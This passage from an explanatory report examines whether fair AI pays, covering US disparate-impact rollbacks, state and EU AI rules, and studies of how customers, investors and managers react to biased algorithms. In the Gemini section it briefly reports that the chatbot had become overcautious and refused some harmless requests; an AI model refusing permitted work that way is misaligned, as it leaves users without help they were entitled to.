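The American government has also changed which claims people can bring. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

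Under the current rule, the Act does not cover neutral practices that happen to harm one group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that a lender still breaks the law if it treats people differently on purpose, or uses a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race or sex. A lender that used college default rates today, as Earnest did, would therefore violate the federal rule only if it meant to favour or exclude a group.

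It is hard to prove that a model's disparity was intentional, because nobody chooses most of a model's patterns, and a developer who never tested for the disparity can truthfully call it an accident. Suppose the change cuts the chance of a claim in the regulator example from 5% to 0.5% and the chance of losing from 40% to 10%. The expected cost of leaving the model alone then falls from $300,000 to $15,000 a year, which is less than most repairs would cost.

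The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A lender that uses such a programme to correct a disparity may now increase its legal risk instead of reducing it. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy could create a similar risk for firms that adjust a model's outputs without telling customers.

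Cooley and KPMG (2026) both note that the Fair Housing Act and state laws still allow claims of disparate impact, so a mortgage lender may face nearly the same risk as before. But a company that makes only student or car loans, in states without such laws, has lost most of its legal reason to look for unintended disparities.

Opponents are challenging the rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB has no power to remove a kind of liability that the Act permits. Two of the four, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that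 the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well decide that the Act never allowed such claims.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' legal side, makes a version of the business case by citing an estimate that financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if they offered Black customers products at the same rates as white customers. But that is revenue, not profit. If most of it were profit, lenders would have a strong reason to pursue it without regulation.

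### Why hiring law has changed less

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on how to assess the effects of hiring algorithms. Lin certified Mobley's age group three weeks after the order. Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* notes that the order does not apply to lawsuits between private parties.

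Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so only Congress can remove it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is not as clearly worded on this point, so the regulator could reverse its own interpretation of the act. Guidance like the EEOC's is even easier to withdraw.

Federal agencies no longer bring these cases, so the chance of a claim depends mostly on private lawyers and the states. Private lawyers often take a share of the award, so they prefer cases in which thousands of people can sue together. Lin's decision in March 2027 therefore matters more to vendors than it would have when the EEOC might have sued on the applicants' behalf.

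### Colorado, Connecticut and the European Union

States can fill some of the gap, but their laws change too. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI Act that required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Colorado has since replaced the Act with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. A company that prepared for the first law may have paid for checks that the second doesn't require.

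In Connecticut, by contrast, employers have been unable since 1 October 2026 to defend themselves against discrimination claims by saying that AI made the decision, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In the formula, this raises w, the chance of losing, but has little effect on c, because an applicant still has to suspect discrimination before she can sue.

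New York City tries to expose the problem earlier by requiring employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias. According to Mills, the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continued for a year could cost over $500,000, probably more than an audit. But the penalty matters only if the city finds the violation, and in December 2025 state auditors criticized the city's enforcement of the law.

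The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone complains. Its AI Act classes systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and requires their developers to check the training data for bias. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million, about 25 times what Earnest paid.

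These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, postponed them. They will now apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The delay affects only the duty to check a model, because European law already prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. Firms that would check hiring or credit systems only because the law requires it can save the expense for another 16 months.

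### Whether firms should keep testing

Some lawyers still advise companies to test for disparate impact. Pinto Brown tells employers to assess their AI tools regularly and to ask vendors for their bias results before buying. One reason is that claims can outlast an administration. The age group in Mobley includes people who applied as far back as September 2020, a period that covers parts of Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second. A company that relaxed its standards whenever a new president took office could have to defend the resulting decisions years later.

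This argument is weaker for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relies on the new rule therefore has some protection against federal claims about its past decisions, but not against claims under state or housing law. Winthrop, another law firm, says the change could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk. That would also remove much of their financial reason for testing.

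In the regulator example, repair costs $150,000 a year. It saves $240,000 if disparate impact applies, and at most $15,000 if an applicant has to prove intent. If the lender has to choose before it knows which rule will govern its decisions, repair is worthwhile only if the chance that disparate impact will apply is above 60%. If repair cost $50,000 instead, that threshold would fall to about 16%.

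A lender can therefore reasonably keep up cheap checks, such as comparing approval rates every few months, while dropping an expensive repair it would have made under the old rule. A company operating in many states has more reason to keep making such repairs, because running one model that satisfies the strictest law may be cheaper than maintaining a separate one for each state. A local lender doesn't have that reason, and the same disparity in its model may cost it almost nothing.

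## How customers, investors and managers respond to biased AI

Fines and settlements over biased AI have mostly been small, so many firms worry more about their reputations. But bad publicity costs a firm money only if somebody acts on it, for example if customers leave or investors sell their shares. Managers may act first to prevent either.

### The survey behind the 62% figure

About 22% of technology leaders surveyed by DataRobot, a company that sells software for building AI models, said their organisation had lost revenue because of biased AI. The survey covered more than 350 technology leaders in the United States and Britain, including chief information officers, IT managers and data scientists. According to the company's press release (DataRobot, 2022), 36% said their organisation had experienced "challenges or direct business impact" because of AI bias. Of that 36%, 62% reported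 losing revenue, which is about 22% of all respondents (0.36 × 0.62). Supporters of the business case often say that 62% of all companies have lost revenue this way, although CIO Dive made clear in its coverage of the survey that the figure applies only to the 36%.

| Reported effect | Share of those who reported harm | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 62% | 22% |
| Lost customers | 61% | 22% |
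| Lost employees | 43% | 15% |
| Legal fees | 35% | 13% |
| Damage to the brand or media backlash | 6% | 2% |

The survey is weak evidence that 22% of firms lost revenue to biased AI, though that share would still be striking if it were accurate. The release gives no amounts, so a firm that lost $500 counts the same as one that lost $50 million. The respondents worked in technology, so they were better placed to know about a faulty model than to know why customers had left. However, some of them only planned to use AI, so 22% would be an underestimate for firms that already used it.

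The survey also had no comparison group. Suppose revenue fell the following year at 30% of the firms that discovered a biased model and at 25% of similar firms that didn't. Bias could then explain the fall at only about 5% of the firms that discovered it. Yet managers at 30% of those firms could truthfully report finding bias and losing revenue, and many would attribute the loss to the bias.

Only 6% of the affected respondents reported damage to the brand or a media backlash, though 61% said they had lost customers, which fits poorly with the argument from reputation. If both figures are right, most of these customers left without any scandal, perhaps because the product served them badly. Respondents may also have been guessing.

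DataRobot had a commercial interest in the answers. Its release reports that 77% of organisations already had a test for bias when they discovered the problem, then recommends the company's own experts for guidance. It also quotes a forecast that the market for responsible AI products would double in 2022. The figures may still be accurate, but a firm shouldn't rely on them to decide how much to spend on fairness.

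### Whether customers punish a biased algorithm

Most people who read about a biased model have never used it, so they will punish the company only if the story angers them. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about hiring that discriminated against women. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decisions, and others that a person had.

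Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when they read about an algorithm turning women away than about a recruiter doing so. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or think it legally liable. The difference arose mainly because people more readily attribute prejudiced motives to a recruiter than to software. The pattern held among tech workers as well as in general online samples.

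A company's reputation also improved less when an algorithm reduced its gender inequality than when employees did. A firm that replaces its recruiters with software may therefore lose less from discriminating and gain less from being fair, which weakens the business case for equitable AI.

In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi ran eight experiments on various harmful errors, not just discrimination. People reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm made the error than when a person did. But this advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed more human, used machine learning, or did a task that was subjective or interactive. Chatbots often have all of these features, so customers may be less forgiving when a company's chatbot insults someone than when its software miscalculates a bill.

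These experiments mostly measured attitudes, and people who think less of a brand often keep buying it. They also compared reactions to biased algorithms with reactions to biased people, so a company could still lose many customers over a biased algorithm, even if it would have lost more over a biased manager.

### How an event study works

Investors leave better records than customers, because a listed company has a new share price every trading day. Researchers use these prices in event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value:

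1. The researcher finds the day on which the news became public.
2. Using an earlier period, such as 255 trading days ending some weeks before the news, she estimates how the company's share price normally moves with the market.
3. She uses the market's actual return on the day of the news to calculate the return she would have expected from the company's shares.
4. She subtracts the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
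5. She adds up the abnormal returns over a few days and checks whether the total is larger than the share price's ordinary fluctuations.

In symbols,

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where AR is the abnormal return, R is the return on the company's shares and Rₘ is the return on the market. α is the company's average return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly its shares respond to the market. If α is 0, β is 1.5, and the company's shares fall by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the expected return is −1.5% and the abnormal return is also −1.5%.

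Without this adjustment, a researcher can easily attribute a fall in share price to the wrong news. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built and then scrapped a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing terms associated with women. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) links the story to an 8% fall in Amazon's share price, from $93.52 on 9 October to $85.97 on 11 October. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 5% over the same two days. If Amazon's β was 1.5, its shares would have fallen by about 8% even without the story, so the abnormal return would be roughly zero.

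### A small study of ten technology firms

In *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Chinchankar (2022) used this method to test whether investors punish companies for biased AI. For each of three news stories, she averaged the abnormal returns of ten large American technology firms.

| News story and date used | Two days ending on that date | That date | Next day |
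|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's hiring tool, 10 October 2018 | 0.12% | −0.68%* | 1.83%* |
| Complaints about the Apple Card, 19 November 2019 | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, 4 December 2020 | −1.46%* | −1.21%* | 1.23% |

*Average abnormal returns. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 5% level or better.*

Chinchankar found no consistent effect. Negative returns became positive the next day, and other news about the ten firms came out at the same time. She concluded there was no evidence that market discipline would make companies prevent bias.

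However, the study had little chance of finding an effect, because averaging over ten firms dilutes any loss to the firm in the news. If Amazon's shares had fallen by 2% and the other nine had not moved, the average would have fallen by only 0.2%. The average could even rise if investors expected rivals to benefit. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns about a similar problem with industry indexes, for example when bad news at the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD.

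The choice of events was also a problem. Google's dismissal of a researcher involved a dispute about AI ethics, not a biased product. The date used for the Apple Card was more than a week after the complaints began, so investors had probably already reacted.

To check her method, Chinchankar applied it to Bill Gates's departure from Microsoft and found that the ten firms' shares had an average abnormal return of more than 8% over two days. His departure alone is unlikely to have raised their value that much, so the method was probably picking up the effects of other news.

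Even a perfect event study of one large company would miss most losses from biased AI. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a researcher could not confidently distinguish a one-day fall from ordinary fluctuation unless it was at least about 3%, or $30 billion. The company could therefore lose several billion dollars because of a biased model without the study detecting it. The $2.5 million that Earnest paid to settle in Massachusetts would be 0.00025% of such a company's value.

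### Larger studies of AI failures

Combining many events reduces the noise. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, which would make the average about 11 times as precise as a single event if the events were independent. Share prices fell after these failures, more at small firms than at large ones and more in recent years than in earlier ones. They fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and, last, fairness.

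This is the most direct evidence on how investors respond to biased AI, and it only weakly supports the business case for equitable AI. Investors do react to faulty AI, but unfairness seems to be the fault that worries them least. A firm might still lose money when an unfair system is also inaccurate, as with speech recognition that makes more errors for Black speakers.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, after AI incidents at five American financial firms. With so few firms, one firm's large loss can dominate the average. If one firm lost 90% of its value and the other four lost 3.8% each, the average would be 21.04%. The study covers AI incidents in general, so it doesn't show what a bank loses when its model is biased.

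For comparison, *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) reports that studies of other corporate scandals usually find share-price falls of about 1% to 2%. The paper examines 31 European data-protection fines, ranging from €450,000 for Twitter to €746 million for Amazon, and concludes that some companies and their shareholders treat fines as an ordinary cost. These fines concerned personal data, not discrimination, but the findings suggest that investors sometimes react little even to a well-publicised penalty.

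### Whether investors price the risk in advance

Investors might also worry about biased AI before anything goes wrong. If they think a company is likely to have a scandal, they will pay less for its shares, which makes raising money more expensive.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made many investors think about AI's risks for the first time. They measured how well each company managed such risks using ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues. They left out technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than build it.

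Over about the next two weeks, shares in low-rated companies did about 4 percentage points worse than those in high-rated companies, after adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI. Investors also began to pay relatively more for options that protect against a severe fall in the low-rated companies' shares. Analysts' earnings forecasts for the two groups did not diverge, so investors seem to have become more worried about rare disasters without lowering their expectations of ordinary profit.

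However, the link was strongest for the part of the ratings that covers data privacy and security. The study didn't measure whether any company's models were biased, so it is better evidence of a business case for managing AI's social risks in general than of one for fairness.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted recurring topics from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from 2016 to 2025 into seven categories of risk. Shen then tested whether investors earned higher returns on shares sensitive to news in a given category. News about discrimination and toxic content didn't form a distinct enough pattern to test. Of the four categories that did, only misinformation had a reliable link with returns, and the biggest peaks in that category came mostly from news about AI regulation.

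Shen argues that a biased model usually harms one company at a time. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies hardly notices a scandal at one of them, so she doesn't demand a higher return for taking that risk. Ceccarelli and Wang assume that investors do demand a higher return for the risk of a disaster at a single firm. If Shen is right, the possibility of a scandal doesn't make it much more expensive for firms to raise money beforehand, but a firm can still lose money when a scandal happens.

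### The Apple Card and Gemini

Two well-known episodes show that bad publicity can be only loosely related to discrimination. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, New York's financial regulator began investigating Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

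In March 2021, after reviewing data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York, the regulator reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes. The bank assessed each person's own income and credit history, although many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit limit. The regulator still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, because customers had struggled to find out why they got a particular limit.

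*Designing for Ethical AI* found no fall in Apple's share price when the story broke. Like the Amazon comparison, this one doesn't adjust for overall market movements, but investors plausibly weren't worried. Apple earns most of its money from phones and other products, and any bad loans or legal claims would have fallen mainly on Goldman Sachs.

A regulator spent more than a year investigating Goldman Sachs over a model it did not find unlawful. A fairer model would not have prevented the investigation, but clearly explaining each customer's credit limit might have.

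In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical figures, and it produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

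On Monday 26 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4.4%, while the S&P 500 fell by about 0.4%. If Alphabet's shares normally move in line with the market (a β of 1), its abnormal return was −4%, a loss of roughly $70 billion in market value. An event study that covered only the two days ending on 22 February would have missed the fall. The shares regained their earlier price within a month, which suggests either that investors had overreacted or that later good news made up for the loss.

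Investors probably cared less about the pictures than about what they implied for Google's ability to compete in AI, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that failures of accuracy do more damage than failures of fairness. Search was Google's main source of profit, and many people thought that chatbots might replace it, whereas the Apple Card was a small part of Apple's business.

Google's fairness work made Gemini worse, and critics often cite it as proof that such work makes AI worse. Google was trying to solve a real problem, since an image model that draws a white man every time someone asks for a doctor serves many users badly. Its mistake was to apply the same correction to requests that had a right answer, such as a picture of a German soldier in 1943. A company can vary the doctors while keeping the soldiers historically accurate, and testing both kinds of request before launch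 would have exposed the fault.

### What companies tell their investors

American companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings roughly indicate what their managers think biased AI might cost. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for fewer than half of discrimination incidents.

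Companies rarely began disclosing discrimination by AI as a risk after an incident. Of the 82 discrimination cases in which the company had not previously disclosed this risk, only one was followed by disclosure in the company's next filing. Either managers thought the incident would cost too little to matter to investors, or they failed to report a risk that did matter. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data on what each incident cost.

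Companies have generally become more open about AI risks since the release of ChatGPT. For a group of harms that includes discrimination, privacy breaches and damage to employment, the share missing from filings fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. Companies began mentioning many kinds of AI risk around the same time, so they were probably responding to public and regulatory attention rather than to their own failures.

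*Whose Risks Count?* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. A company may therefore be able to reduce its losses by disclosing the risk in its annual report, without improving its model.

### How managers respond to arguments about bias

A manager who fears a scandal over biased AI can repair the model or stop using it. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested which arguments push managers towards each choice by randomly assigning business decision-makers to read different activists' arguments about AI and fairness.

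Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to abandon AI and have people review cases instead. They also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. This happened even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities, and even when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer. Arguments that compared AI with the company's existing practice had the opposite effect.

Suppose a company's recruiters select 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women for interviews, and a model that replaces them selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The model is biased, and a journalist could write a damaging story about it. But if the company drops the model for that reason, the gap between men and women will grow from 10 percentage points back to 20. A manager who compared the model with the recruiters would keep it and try to close the remaining gap.

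AI doesn't always compare well with human decision-makers. In Li and colleagues' study of hiring, one algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did, but another chose fewer. Managers therefore have to compare each model with the process it would replace.

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether a "scientific veneer" made arguments more persuasive. It changed what managers chose, but gave neither supporters nor critics of AI an advantage. Managers may therefore give too much weight to a scientific-looking argument, whichever side it supports.

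The experiment exposes a weakness in the reputational argument for fairness. A company warned that biased AI will lead to lawsuits and scandals can avoid being caught with a biased algorithm by going back to human decisions. If Bigman and colleagues are right, people who find out that recruiters discriminated will be angrier than they would be at a biased algorithm. But discrimination scattered across many recruiters' decisions is harder to detect, because an auditor can run thousands of test cases through a model and can't do the same with recruiters.

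### Objections to arguing for fairness from profit

Some critics think that people who want fairer AI should not argue from profit at all. Companies have argued for much longer that hiring a diverse workforce is profitable, and research on that argument gives two reasons for caution.

The evidence linking diversity to profit may not hold up. In several reports since 2015, the consultancy McKinsey found that companies with more ethnically diverse executives tended to be more profitable. Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, repeated the analysis as closely as they could with companies in the S&P 500. They found no statistically significant relationship between diversity and profit margins, sales growth or returns to shareholders.

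They also pointed out that McKinsey measured profits over the years before it measured diversity, so even a real correlation could mean that profitable companies go on to hire more diverse executives. The IBM survey linking spending on AI ethics with higher profit from AI has a similar weakness, because companies that already profit from AI can afford to spend more on ethics.

Green and Hand's results don't show that diversity harms companies. But a company that adopted a diversity policy only because of McKinsey's figures would have no reason to keep the policy if it came to doubt the figures. The same would be true of a lender that made its model fairer only because of DataRobot's survey.

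The other reason is that the argument can put off the people it is supposed to help. *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) found that about 80% of Fortune 500 companies justified diversity by its benefits to the business, while fewer than 5% justified it as a matter of fairness. Its experiments tested how LGBTQ professionals, women in science and technology, and Black students responded to such statements from a possible employer.

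People who read the business case for diversity expected to feel less belonging at the company, and were less interested in working there, than people who read a fairness argument. They worried that the company would treat them as representatives of a group that was useful to it. A company that gave no justification for valuing diversity did better than one that made either argument.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI. A loan applicant may care more about the decision than about the bank's reasons for making it fairly. But a bank that advertised its fair model as a way to find profitable customers in minority neighbourhoods could well make those customers suspicious.

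Defenders of the business case reply that it gets fairness work funded, which is why many practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review use it. Georgeac and Rattan's findings are about what companies tell outsiders, so a team could make the commercial argument to its finance director without putting it in an advertisement.

In *The Money or the Morals?* (2019), Mayer and colleagues found that when employees tried to win managers' support on social issues, moral language could work better than economic language if they tied it to the company's values and mission. Making a business case for equitable AI is still reasonable, but profit may not persuade managers better than ethics does.

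A team that does argue from profit will make a stronger case with a specific claim. At a lender, for example, the team could identify creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects and, once the lender approves them, count how many repay their loans. A team that quotes the 62% figure to win a budget will have no way to show a year later that the money prevented any loss.
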